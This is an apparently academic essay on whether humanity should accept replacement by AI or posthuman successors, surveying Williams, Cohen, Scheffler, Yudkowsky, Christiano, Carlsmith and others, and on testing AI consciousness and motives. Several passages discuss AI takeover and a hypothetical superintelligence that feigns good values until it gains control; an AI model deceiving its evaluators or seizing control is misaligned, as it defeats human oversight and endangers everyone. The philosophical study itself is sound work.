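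Singer, whom Grau quotes, would answer Williams's question with "I'm on the side that does what is right". He compares the urge to back one's species to the urge to back one's tribe. But he thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could ever find that only our removal would prevent something worse. Savulescu says that self-interest can justify fighting back even where morality does not. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether someone who appeals only to universal morality could justify resistance. Savulescu also allows that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives rather than continue the human line. So Williams was right about where his opponents' principles could lead, but they don't think this refutes those principles.

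Williams's argument defends the resisters much better than it shows that the collaborators are wrong. Someone who feels no loyalty to humanity can answer his final question with "theirs". Williams can call that person disloyal, but his argument leaves him no neutral grounds for calling the answer a mistake.

### Whether loyalty to a species is like loyalty to a race

Favouring one's own species is usually called speciesism. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of it at a party in 2015, according to a report quoted in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). The term implies a comparison with racism and sexism, which Williams thinks fails. When racists had to defend themselves, they rarely said only "he's black". They made claims about intelligence or character that, if true, would have been relevant to a job or a vote. But "it's a human being" works as a reason without such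 support. Savulescu replies that this difference is an accident of history, since racists could also have cited race alone as a reason. Grau grants that the difference is contingent but says that a contingent fact about us can still be deep. Williams admits that the difference doesn't prove that the human attitude is innocent, and a critic could say that a prejudice nobody even tries to support is worse.

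Williams has a better reason for treating the two cases differently. A man who thinks that the only question about women is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because women can speak for themselves. With other animals that is the only question, since they can neither give nor demand justifications. But this distinction does not support extending the argument to a machine that could understand our reasons and object to them. Such a machine would be in the position of Williams's aliens, and he says that anyone who thought the only question was how to treat the aliens would have seriously underestimated the problem.

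Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary, because it depends on genes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half of the people around us have bodies based on silicon rather than carbon. We would probably not be very bothered. Grau agrees, but says this is because "human being" in ordinary moral thought means "one of us" rather than a biological category. People had this sense of the term long before genetics, and it would still include the silicon neighbours. This defence is reasonable, but it makes loyalty to human beings less exclusive than most defenders of humanity would like. If silicon neighbours can be human in this sense, a machine that had grown up among us and shared our life might have a claim to be human too.

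What people do out of loyalty also matters. Racism is terrible mostly because of the domination and cruelty that racists inflict on others. A minority that refuses to let a stronger group absorb it does none of that, and Williams observes that many people accept group loyalty in subordinate groups while condemning it in dominant ones. Human beings are now the dominant party in their dealings with machines, but they would be the subordinate one if superintelligence arrived. So someone could consistently think that species loyalty is a poor excuse for mistreating a conscious machine and a good reason not to let such machines remove us.

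Williams also attacks the standpoint from which people usually make the charge. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much well-being they produce, often appeal to an ideal observer who knows everything and takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams argues that this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that if we really acted on it, we would annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu both reply that the observer would take on all the happiness as well, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect it to choose annihilation. Grau defends Williams with the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Alyosha refuses to build a happy world on the torture of one child. But Grau accepts that refusing to create a world is different from destroying one that exists. Singer's answer seems enough to block the conclusion about annihilation, though it doesn't show that human beings could live by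 the observer's standard.

### Preferring one's own kind

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery (2025) opposes replacing human beings because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She concedes to successionists that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. But she would not sterilize or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she objects to a philosophy that implies she should choose such a replacement for everyone.

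Panickssery accepts very gradual improvement, like our own evolution from apes, if each generation endorses the next and gives birth to it. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. She is even inclined to accept editing herself, gene by gene, into her own remote descendant, if she could seriously reflect on each step. Like anyone who approves a long series of changes one at a time, she risks letting small losses add up.

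The economist Robin Hanson would say that Panickssery has drawn the line in the wrong place. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, quotes his claims that human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants" and that an instinct to fight them for being strange is an evolutionary mistake. Panickssery's llama story is a fair answer to "literally", since rearing a creature does not make you its ancestor. But the story understates how much machines may inherit from us, because today's AI systems learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, while her llamas learned nothing from the chimps.

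One reader of her post raised a different objection, that people also have a hardwired urge to hurt those who oppose them, and a decent person works hard to suppress it. So inheriting a preference is not enough, and we need some reason to endorse it. Another reader answered that a preference for one's own kind, unlike the urge to hurt, need not get in the way of our other aims. That depends on whether conscious AIs already exist. If they were living among us, acting on a wish for a world full of humans could harm them greatly. Before anyone has built them, acting on that wish harms nobody, at least on a person-affecting view.

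Panickssery also expects most people to share her preference. This gives her an argument to offer utilitarians who think well-being consists in people getting what they want, since they have to count the wish of billions of people that humanity should continue. They could still outweigh that wish with a large enough number of satisfied machines, though Williams's resisters would consider this irrelevant.

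### Keeping a valuable thing because it exists

G. A. Cohen, a left-wing political philosopher, defended a conservative attitude towards valuable things in "Rescuing Conservatism", published in 2011, two years after his death. Someone who cares only about the amount of value in the world should be willing to destroy a good thing whenever a slightly better one could replace it. Cohen thought this view misunderstands what it is to value something. If I value a painting, I want that painting to survive, even if another could be just as beautiful. He added that people also value things for their personal connection with them, such as the old eraser he had used for most of his career and would not have swapped for a better one.

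To apply this to humanity, we must decide what the existing valuable thing is. Each human being is one, which is a strong reason not to kill anybody. But everyone now alive will die anyway, and if the last generation chose to have no children, nobody would have destroyed an existing person. To object to a peaceful extinction on Cohen's grounds, we must count humanity itself as a valuable thing, like a language or an old college that outlives its members. This is plausible enough, but a college can change its rules, buildings and subjects over the centuries and still be the same college. Humanity might likewise survive slow change, so the argument is much stronger against replacement than against transformation.

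This argument also protects less of humanity than people might expect. In the earlier illustration of Shiller's argument, the all-human world scored 600 points, the all-artificial world 1,800, and the mixed world, with only 10 humans in it, 1,680. If we add 500 points to any world in which humanity survives, because humanity is an existing valuable thing, the all-human world scores 1,100, the all-artificial world still scores 1,800, and the mixed world scores 2,180. A larger bonus would not help the all-human world overtake the mixed one, because both receive it, so the argument could still favor a world with very few humans.

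Cohen would have disliked this arithmetic, but he allowed that a big enough gain could justify losing something that exists, so he cannot avoid comparisons altogether. Critics may also suspect that his view is only status quo bias made to sound respectable. He can answer the reversal test, though, because someone can want to keep what exists without claiming that it is better than the alternatives. Once posthumans existed, their defenders could use the same argument against anyone who wanted to go back.

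### The people who come after us

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that most people would be deeply distressed and that many of their activities would lose their point, such as starting research on a cure for cancer that might take fifty years. He thinks people would also lose heart in the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where humans have become infertile. Nobody dies early in that world, so sympathy for victims can't explain the distress. Scheffler thinks that we rely on strangers who do not yet exist far more than we realise.

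The philosopher Harry Frankfurt replied that many things people care about for their own sake would keep their value. A string quartet would sound as good as before, and a patient in pain would still want relief. Scheffler's claim is partly a prediction about how people would feel, and nobody has tested it. But even if Frankfurt is right about music, many of the things people work hardest at, such as science, political reform and bringing up children, are for a future they won't see.

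Posthumans might fill the role of the people who come after us. Suppose that the infertile world of James's novel also contained a thriving civilization of machines. Cancer research would still be pointless if the machines had no cells. Mathematicians could be fairly content, because the machines could carry on from the last human proof. A novelist would be somewhere in between, because the machines might understand every word about hunger or jealousy without having felt either. These differences are why Danaher's argument for artificial offspring requires the offspring to have human-like lives.

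In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), the critic Adam Kirsch makes a claim similar to Scheffler's. If we knew that our whole species would disappear in fifty years, he writes, the projects that give our lives meaning would become absurd. Ćirković agrees, but only if "disappear" means to vanish without a trace. He doesn't think the claim holds if people turn into something that keeps all human values, knowledge and creativity and adds more. So Scheffler's argument gives us no reason to refuse successors who would take up our projects and care how they turned out, though it does count against leaving the world to machines that stored our books and had no interest in them.

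Scheffler's argument also becomes weaker the further away humanity's end is. He discusses the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. We laugh at him because almost everyone knows that humanity cannot last for ever and carries on anyway. We seem to need only a long future, so the argument supports preventing an early end more than it supports preserving human beings permanently.

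### Arguments from human nature

Fukuyama, Habermas and Agar object to changing people, even when a large and flourishing population would remain. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama argues that equal respect depends on something all human beings share. If we strip away a person's accidental features, such as skin colour, looks and social class, an essential quality remains that deserves respect, which he calls Factor X. In his view, Factor X is reason, language, emotion and consciousness together in a human whole. We owe that whole to our evolved nature, and someone who altered one part might damage the rest without understanding how.

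Treating Factor X as a combination has the advantage that no single ability decides who counts. But Fukuyama then needs to say how much of the combination can change before the respect is no longer due. Babies and people with advanced dementia lack parts of it, and he doesn't want to exclude them. An enhanced person might have all of it and more. Bostrom's reply that posthumans could gain moral status without anyone else losing it is also hard to answer with Factor X alone. Fukuyama's political worry is less vulnerable to these objections, because people who believed they were a superior kind might stop treating others as equals even if philosophers had proved that they shouldn't.

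Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (published in English in 2003), discusses children whose parents choose their genes. Parents have always tried to shape their children, but a teenager can argue with her parents' expectations and reject them, which she cannot do with genes they chose for her. Habermas fears that people who knew someone had designed them would find it hard to see their lives as their own, or to see themselves as their designers' equals. He accepts genetic intervention to prevent serious disease, because we can assume the child would have agreed to it.

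An obvious objection to Habermas is that nobody chooses their genes anyway. A child whose talent for music came from chance has no more control over it than a child whose parents selected it, and either child can refuse to practise. Early upbringing can be just as hard to undo. Habermas would say that the relation to another person matters, since a designer has intentions for us and chance does not. That difference is real, but its importance depends on how narrow the intentions are. Parents who selected for good general health would leave a child freer than parents who selected for musical talent because they wanted a concert pianist.

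Habermas's objection applies more strongly to artificial minds, though he was not writing about them. Moravec's robots would enjoy serving because an engineer had made them that way, and no parent could design a child that closely. If such a machine were a person, making it pursue our aims would be just what Habermas condemns. This is a problem for anyone who wants a successor, because the more carefully we design its motives to be good, the less it is the author of its own life.

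Agar accepts moderate enhancement, but in *Humanity's End* (2010) he argues against radical enhancement, which would raise people's abilities far beyond what is now possible for human beings. He argues that values are partly relative to species. Experiences that human beings rightly prize may be worth little to a posthuman, and vice versa. In his view, someone deciding today whether to become a posthuman should decide by what is good for a human being, and by that standard the change could be a loss even if the resulting posthuman was delighted with it.

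Critics can point out that we often make choices that will change our values. Having a child, for example, usually changes what people care about, yet choosing to have one is not irrational. Agar can reply that prospective parents know many other parents and can see how they have changed, while nobody has met a posthuman. He also offers a wager against uploading our minds. Someone who uploads dies if computers can't be conscious, and may gain only a little if they can, because medicine will by then be very good for people who keep their bodies. The wager depends on that assumption about medicine, and a dying patient with no other treatment could sensibly choose to upload.

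Agar's argument gives little reason not to create children who are posthuman from the start, because they never held human values and so lose nothing by their own standards. Habermas's argument does count against creating such children, but not against an adult freely altering her own body and mind. Neither argument counts directly against building a separate race of machines while leaving human beings as they are.

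### Whether transhumanism is a kind of antihumanism

Kirsch regards both transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, and "Anthropocene antihumanists", who think the planet would be better off without us, as looking forward to a world without humanity. He comes close to suggesting that every plan to improve human beings leads to their disappearance, in which case we wouldn't need to distinguish transformation from replacement. Ćirković, an astronomer who reviews Kirsch's book from the transhumanist side, calls the symmetry between the two groups false.

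His main argument comes from biology, where new forms of life usually do not wipe out the old ones. After cells with nuclei evolved around two billion years ago, bacteria, which have none, found more places to live. Mammals spread after the dinosaurs, and birds and lizards did well alongside them. He concludes that posthumans could exist without harming people who stayed as they are, and he dismisses the fear that advanced AI will exterminate us as "unsupported nonsense".

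His biological examples show that succession need not mean extinction, but they don't show that it won't. A newcomer most threatens the species that live as it does and need the same things. Williams mentions in passing that the other hominid species have disappeared, "probably with our assistance", and they are a closer comparison for us than bacteria. Yudkowsky and Soares, whom Ćirković cites as an example of the fear, argue that the machines now in prospect would be unlikely to care about us, not that every step in evolution kills its predecessors. Examples of lizards and birds do not answer their argument.

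Ćirković is more convincing when he distinguishes transhumanism from antihumanism by their aims. He writes that most living transhumanists regard the extinction of ordinary humans as neither necessary nor desirable. Extinction also prevents all further choices, whereas enhanced people could still change their minds. He compares the positions to a triangle in which transhumanism and Kirsch's ordinary humanism are close together and antihumanism is far from both. But he defines transhumanism broadly, as any view on which the human condition is not fixed and can be rationally improved. That definition includes both a doctor who wants to slow ageing and Shiller, who recommends that we arrange our own extinction. The doctor's view is close to Kirsch's. Shiller wants more well-being in the world, while the antihumanists want less damage to nature, but he too would leave a world without human beings.

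Ćirković also claims that people cannot settle for ordinary humanism, because evolution and culture will go on changing us whatever we decide. He may be right that no generation can keep human nature the same forever. But a society can still refuse particular changes, as most countries have done with human cloning, and slow others down enough to see their effects.

### Stopping AI or limiting it

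None of these arguments gives us a reason to stop AI that remains a tool. A program that finds tumours in X-rays does not remove or redesign anyone, or end humanity's projects. The arguments justify halting AI development only if we also accept that the systems now in development would probably replace us or take control for good, and that milder limits would not prevent it. Panickssery rejects the first premise because she thinks the risk that AI will wipe us out is low in absolute terms. In her post, she therefore argues against wanting replacement but does not call for research to stop.

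For people who accept both premises, Williams provides the best reason to stop. His resisters do not have to prove that the aliens are wicked or mistaken, nor would we have to prove that a superintelligence would be worse than we are before declining to make way for it. We are also in an easier position than they are, because their aliens have already landed, while we can resist superintelligence by not building it, which harms no one who exists. Cohen's argument also supports stopping, because nobody could restore humanity once it was lost. Scheffler's does so only if humanity would end soon and the machines would not carry on what we care about.

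The arguments from human nature support limiting how a technology is used. Fukuyama called for regulators who would distinguish therapy from enhancement, not for an end to biotechnology. Someone who agreed with Habermas could forbid a fertility clinic to use AI to select children's talents but allow the same system to look for the causes of inherited disease. Agar's argument is a reason to refuse an upload or a radical brain implant, but it does not apply to a chatbot.

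Handing over control is the hardest case. Williams's managerial aliens kill nobody, yet he still expects some of us to resist them. If people could keep control of very capable AI, they could avoid being ruled in that way by reserving the important decisions for themselves. But even Suleyman, who wants limits of this sort, has met nobody who can guarantee that control. Until somebody can, requiring that such systems stay under human control would in practice forbid building them.

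## What a successor would need for its existence to be good

Moravec would welcome only machines that share our values, and Shiller only machines that live much better than we do, so people who accept either argument still need to know what the machines would be like. Someone who would welcome a good successor to humanity also has a reason to stop a bad one, because it would take the good one's place as well as ours.

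### How one missing value could ruin the future

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* gives the best-known argument that most possible successors would be bad. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it inherit human morals in detail, along with our standards for revising them. He would be happy with a galaxy of beings who look nothing like us and whose life stories we could never understand, but he thinks a future without our values would be dull rather than wonderfully strange.

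Yudkowsky illustrates this with minds that have almost all of our values but lack one. A mind that lacked only our dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. One that wanted our feelings but didn't care whether they matched reality might feel that it had found love or made a discovery without doing either. One that cared about real discoveries but not about experience might fill the universe with achievements that nobody enjoyed. He says he doesn't know whether this last kind of mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

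Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not necessarily find endless repetition pointless, because it is pointless only to a mind that already wants variety. Someone who moved to a town with fifty restaurants and cared only about how good dinner was would try enough of them to be fairly sure which was best, then eat there every night. Computer scientists call the trying exploration and the settling down exploitation. Human beings get tired of the best restaurant, but for a machine without boredom, going anywhere else would just mean a worse dinner. However intelligent it was, such a machine would have a reason to explore only while it might find something better.

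Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has argued more hopefully that we would have little to fear from the conclusions of machines that reflect on ethics. If some things are objectively valuable, then on standard views we should pursue them even when we want something else. If nothing is, reflective AIs would work out an improved version of human values. But this holds only if the machine cares about objective value or starts from human values. A machine that reflected only on how to make more paperclips would do neither. The argument is therefore a reason to want a successor that cares about ethics, but getting one is a separate problem.

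The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees a problem with Yudkowsky's position. He argues that "deep atheism", his term for a fundamental mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence, can lead people to want extreme control over the universe. If a slight difference in values would ruin the future, then I should also dread a future run by another person, because no two people value exactly the same things. Yet most of us think a world run by decent strangers would be well worth having. Yudkowsky could reply that people share the essentials, such as boredom and love, and differ only in how much weight they give them. That seems right, but then a successor might also weigh them differently and still make a good future.

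*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, has become a stereotype, and that people too readily assume an unaligned AI would have alien or random preferences. Today's systems learn from human writing, so their aims are unlikely to be random. This is a fair correction, but a machine, like a con artist, can know what people value without valuing it too.

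How fragile value is also depends on how power is distributed. If thousands of machines with different aims had to trade with each other and obey common laws, one that lacked a particular value would do limited damage. If a single machine controlled everything, nobody could make up for what it lacked. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore most plausible in the future he expects, in which the first superintelligence shuts out all competitors.

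### A rich civilisation with nobody in it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes how consciousness could disappear even if nobody wanted it to. Suppose companies can run human minds as software and copy their best workers. Each copy costs money to run, so employers prefer copies that spend less time on music, friendship and rest. Later they replace parts of each mind with standard modules that do the same work more cheaply. If consciousness isn't needed for that work, competition might remove it piece by piece. The result would be a society with great wealth and advanced technology but nobody to enjoy them, which Bostrom calls "a Disneyland without children". Outside observers might not notice the loss, because the economy would keep growing.

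In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander hopes that consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, so that anything clever enough to outcompete us would be at least as conscious as we are. But he also thinks consciousness might accompany only a few of the many useful ways to process information. In that case, the most efficient machines could easily lack it.

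A future can also contain consciousness and be terrible. Pain probably evolved because it is an effective way to make animals avoid damage. A superintelligence indifferent to suffering might, for the same reason, build worker machines that feel pain, and a universe full of them would be worse than an empty one.

### Christiano on unaligned successors

In his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes whether an AI can suffer from whether it wants good things. If it can suffer, we shouldn't mistreat it, but we need not be happy with whatever it chooses to do, just as we need not be happy with what a human tyrant does. He thinks what an AI wants matters more for the long-run future than what it feels, because it will use the universe's resources to get what it wants.

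Many people expect to be happy for our AI descendants because they think of them as children. Christiano says it would be just as accurate to think of them as corporations, and he imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit. He also worries that companies will soon be able to make AI that is better than humans at seeming human. If we sympathised with whatever looked sympathetic, we could hand the universe to the automated PepsiCo.

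Christiano believes some unaligned AIs would be good successors. By "aligned" he means only that an AI is trying to do what its makers want, so a machine with excellent aims of its own could count as unaligned. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If we score extinction as 0 and an aligned AI as 1, a good successor has to be worth at least 0.9. When he forced himself to guess, he put the value of what unaligned AIs do for themselves at about 25 per cent of what we lose by failing to align them. He added that more thought could move this figure to zero or to over 90 per cent.

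His main reason is the golden rule. If we met aliens, we would want them to treat us decently, so we should be willing to treat them decently too. He develops this with a thought experiment:

1. We simulate the Earth and let evolution run until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours.
2. We show its people the real world and give them control of it.
3. If every civilisation did the same, each would give up its own home and get a new one in somebody else's simulation. That might be better for everyone than a 10 per cent risk of extinction.
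4. Selfish civilisations would accept a new world and keep the old one. So we should hand over only to people who would have done the same for others.

Christiano calls this plan completely insane and hideously intractable. He uses it to argue that we could have a good reason to give the world to minds that nobody designed to serve us. But the last step would require us to predict how an alien society would behave at the most important moment in its history, which might be as hard as alignment. The people in the simulation would also have evolved much as we did, so we can learn little from the example about a machine that a company trained to make money.

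Christiano would much prefer an aligned AI, even if he knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. With an aligned AI, people could think for longer and still hand over control later, but they couldn't take it back from a successor that wanted to keep it. He therefore sees a good unaligned successor as a fallback in case alignment proves too difficult.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold in *Human Extinction and AI* that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it. But they think that if climate change or an incurable virus brought us to the brink of extinction, it might be useful to have envisioned a successor that could preserve our value and pass it on. Even a mediocre successor might then be better than nothing. This does not make it acceptable to build the same machine while humanity is healthy, especially if the machine is what endangers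 us.

### Other people's conditions

Alexander imagines two futures. In one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember us fondly, argue about politics and make art we would understand no better than a caveman would understand *Ulysses*. In the other, an unconscious paperclip maximizer kills everyone and erases all records of human history to use their atoms. He could accept something close to the first future, depending on the details. He hopes a successor would be conscious, consist of many individuals rather than one hive mind, and care about art, science and philosophy. Some science would probably survive in any future, since even a paperclip maximizer has to study physics. Music might not, because it seems to be a by-product of how human brains happen to work.

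Alexander doesn't think we can avoid the problem by merging with the machines. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects the same to happen elsewhere, so that by the time people can merge with AI, the human part will only slow it down. His argument is about who would win a competition, though, and someone might want to merge for other reasons.

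His last condition is about how the successor takes over. Like Williams, he thinks we should fight aliens who came to kill us, but he appeals to rights rather than loyalty. Aliens who were willing to violate our rights to life and property would be less superior than they thought. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI that didn't want to replace us by force. He doesn't expect AIs that meet his conditions to appear by default.

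Daniel Faggella, who hosts symposia and interviews on the subject, asks for something less human. On his website he describes a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It should be conscious, and it should keep expanding its powers and forms of experience, a process he calls autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-creation. It need not preserve human beings or their values. These criteria avoid the charge that we only want a copy of ourselves, but they do not require kindness. A conscious successor that kept developing new abilities and used them to torment others would seem to satisfy both.

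Guests on The Trajectory have given their own answers. The title of the *Martin Rees* episode attributes to the British cosmologist the view that we should step aside for AIs if they are conscious. According to the *Joe Carlsmith* episode, Carlsmith's successor is a wiser civilisation that uses AI, which need not involve replacement.

Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* is mainly about how agents with different values should treat each other and share power. He thinks our values include tolerance, gentleness and respect for other people's boundaries, so it would be odd to defend human values by seizing control of everything. He isn't a pacifist, though, and doesn't think we should tolerate an AI that tries to kill us. The series adds to the discussion the idea that a good outcome depends on how people and machines reach it as well as on what is left at the end.

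| Author | Must it be conscious? | What must it value? | What else matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Somebody in the future must be | Human morals in detail, including how we revise them | It may look and live nothing like us |
| Christiano | Less important than what it wants | Things that would be good if it got them | An aligned AI is still better, because we can change our minds |
| Alexander | Yes | Art, science and philosophy | Many individuals, and no takeover by force |
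| Faggella | Yes | Growth in its powers and experience | Human values need not survive |
| Carlsmith | Conscious beings have claims on us | Respect for those who differ from it | Wisdom, and fair sharing of power |

### What researchers can check now

The most developed method for assessing consciousness in AI comes from *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 report by the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long and 17 colleagues. They start from scientific theories of consciousness in humans, work out which features a system would need to be conscious under each theory, and look for those features in how an AI system works. They don't ask the system whether it is conscious, because a system that has learned from human writing will talk about feelings whether or not it has any.

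According to global workspace theory, for example, the brain has many specialised processes running in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a limited shared space that makes it available to all of them. An AI system that satisfied this theory would need specialised modules, a bottleneck through which they compete to send information, and a way to broadcast the selected information to all of them. Butlin, Long and colleagues drew up 14 indicators of consciousness from this and other theories. They found that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. In a later version, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025, they use the indicators to raise or lower confidence that a system is conscious, rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

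A 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models can detect their own internal states. He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces inside a model. He then told the model that he might insert such a pattern, inserted it in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, noticed the pattern and named the concept in about a fifth of trials, and it hardly ever claimed to notice one when he had inserted nothing. It often reported the pattern before writing anything related to the concept, so in those cases it can't have inferred the pattern from its own words. According to some theories, a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state, and if those theories are right, this result is weak evidence for consciousness. But a machine can probably detect its own states without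 feeling anything, as a car does when it detects low oil pressure.

In January 2026, Shiller and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities published a statistical model that combines many theories and kinds of evidence about consciousness. They concluded that the evidence is against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and that it is much weaker than the evidence against consciousness in simpler programs. The result might be different for newer language models.

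These methods are only as reliable as the theories behind them. Butlin, Long and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. If that is wrong, a machine could have all 14 indicators and feel nothing. Researchers also dispute how well the theories explain consciousness in humans. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories, reported tests of two leading theories on 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of both. Even a perfect test for consciousness would not show whether a machine was happy or what it would do with the world.

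Testing a conscious machine's motives would also raise a moral problem. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them threaten humanity. To find out whether such a system was safe, developers might confine it, deceive it with staged situations and rewrite its desires. We would object strongly to treating a person this way. So the stronger the evidence that a candidate is conscious, the harder it becomes to justify the experiments needed to decide whether to trust it.

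### Whether feeling needs a living body

Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that no silicon machine could be a fit successor. He thinks we can feel because a central nervous system connects our minds with the physical world. When we are afraid, for example, our hearts beat faster, our pupils widen and blood moves to our muscles. He thinks a machine could represent fear but not have it, because a nervous system has to grow and nobody can manufacture or simulate one. He also argues that we know murder is wrong because we know what suffering feels like. In his view, an AI might behave lovingly because it had calculated that this would serve its goals, much as a psychopath imitates empathy, but it could change its mind in a single processing cycle.

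The comparison weakens Stewart's argument, because psychopaths and many murderers also have central nervous systems, so having one evidently isn't enough to make anyone good. It is harder to decide whether feeling requires one. The philosopher John Searle observed that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. But a computer that simulates a calculator really does add. The dispute is over whether feeling is more like rain or like addition, and Stewart offers no experiment that could settle it. If he is right, neither replacement by computers nor uploading would be a good future, but people could still transform themselves as long as they remained biologically alive.

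### Two successors compared

Suppose two companies each build a superintelligence, and the machines are equally capable. One, Loop, is conscious. It has found the most pleasant experience it can have, and it wants to use all the matter it can reach, including us, to repeat that experience. The other, Gardener, has no experiences. It wants the universe to contain a great variety of conscious beings who make discoveries, love each other and run their own lives, and it would leave existing people alone.

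Yudkowsky would reject Loop, which is almost exactly his example of a mind without boredom. Gardener's future has most of what he asks for, since somebody would be around to enjoy it. Christiano's criteria also favour Gardener, because it wants good things, though he would still prefer an AI that let us reconsider. Alexander would condemn Loop for killing us. Gardener isn't conscious, but it would spread consciousness, which Alexander fears will vanish from the universe. Carlsmith would like Gardener's respect for others, but he might worry about a single machine having so much power over them.

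Faggella's criteria exclude Loop because it has stopped developing and Gardener because it feels nothing, although some of the beings Gardener creates might be worthy successors. Stewart would also reject both machines, and would expect Gardener's good intentions not to last. If consciousness were the only requirement, as the title of Rees's interview suggests, we should step aside for Loop.

Some moral theories would support this. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* discusses three views of why humans matter more than other animals: because we have richer pleasures and pains, because we are rational, or because we flourish in activities such as friendship. On the pleasure view, a "superpleasure machine" that was vastly happier than any human might deserve much more weight than we do. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters could therefore prefer Loop if its repeated experience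 was pleasant enough. People who find that absurd have a reason to doubt that pleasure is all that matters.

By most of these authors' standards, a test that detected only consciousness would select the wrong machine. We would also need to know what each machine wanted, but Loop would have good reason to talk like Gardener until it was in control.

### How much we would need to know

Christiano's definition gives a rough idea of the standard of proof. Suppose every candidate successor is either as good as an aligned AI or worthless. A candidate then needs at least a 90 per cent chance of being good to be worth more than his gamble. Suppose also that 100 of 400 candidates are good, in line with his 25 per cent guess, and that we have a test that gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time. It would pass 90 of the good candidates and 30 of the 300 bad ones, so a candidate that passed would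 have only a 75 per cent chance of being good. To reach 90 per cent, the test could pass no more than 10 of the bad candidates, even if all of them were trying to fool it. Nobody has a test of a superintelligence's values that comes close to this. The standard would have to be higher still if some of the bad candidates would create enormous suffering.

Until somebody can tell Gardener from Loop before switching either on, wanting a good successor is a reason to slow down. Even a reliable test would not by itself be a reason to hurry, because a machine that would be a good successor today would still be one in twenty years, and by then people might have found a better one. Accelerationists would still have to show that waiting would do more harm than the extra knowledge would do good.

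## Who may decide, and whether humans could live beside their successors

Even someone who could tell a good successor from a bad one might have no right to switch on the good one. The result would affect everyone on Earth and could kill them, and hardly any of them would have taken part in the decision. But a ban on such machines would also bind people who never agreed to it.

### Consent to building and consent to a ban

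Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of professing respect for democracy while releasing extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. A transhumanist essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's website makes a similar accusation against neo-Luddites, arguing that they want to decide for everyone alive and everyone yet to be born, while transhumanists want to decide only about themselves. It adds that a ban takes a choice away from people, but making a technology available "forces a decision on no one", and concludes that the neo-Luddites are the ones guilty of hubris.

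The charge is fair against people who would forbid adults to change themselves. If a woman wants a brain implant to improve her memory, and the operation endangers nobody else, a state that forbids it puts its own preferences above hers. Creating a new person is different. One commenter on the essay would let people do most things to themselves but forbid them to make genetically engineered children.

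Superintelligence is even less of a private choice than the brain implant, because people who refuse it still have to share a planet with it. Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that people in San Francisco constantly discuss the probability of human extinction, and that many put it at 10 per cent or higher. With eight billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 million expected deaths, nearly all of them among people who had no say. So the charge of forcing a choice on others applies to the developers at least as much as to their opponents.

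The Lifeboat essay contains a counterexample to its own claim. According to the essay, the original Luddites feared that automated looms would take their work and so limit their choices and freedoms. If they were right, the looms did force something on weavers who never used one. The essay adds that the Luddites would happily have put down their hammers if the government had paid everyone an income from taxes on automation. Compensation is a reasonable principle for many technologies, since people can often accept a change they didn't choose if someone makes up their loss, but it offers nothing to people whom the technology kills.

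Deciding not to build a machine also imposes something on people, though opponents of AI sometimes write as though it didn't. A patient with an incurable disease may die because a ban delayed the cure, and she didn't agree to the ban either. Her complaint is weaker than that of someone a superintelligence kills, because the ban withholds a benefit that nobody yet has, while the developers create a new danger. She can reply that the ban also stops people who are trying to help her, which is true and a good reason to keep any ban narrow. If Suleyman is right that specialised medical AI can find the cures, a ban on superintelligence alone would harm her much less.

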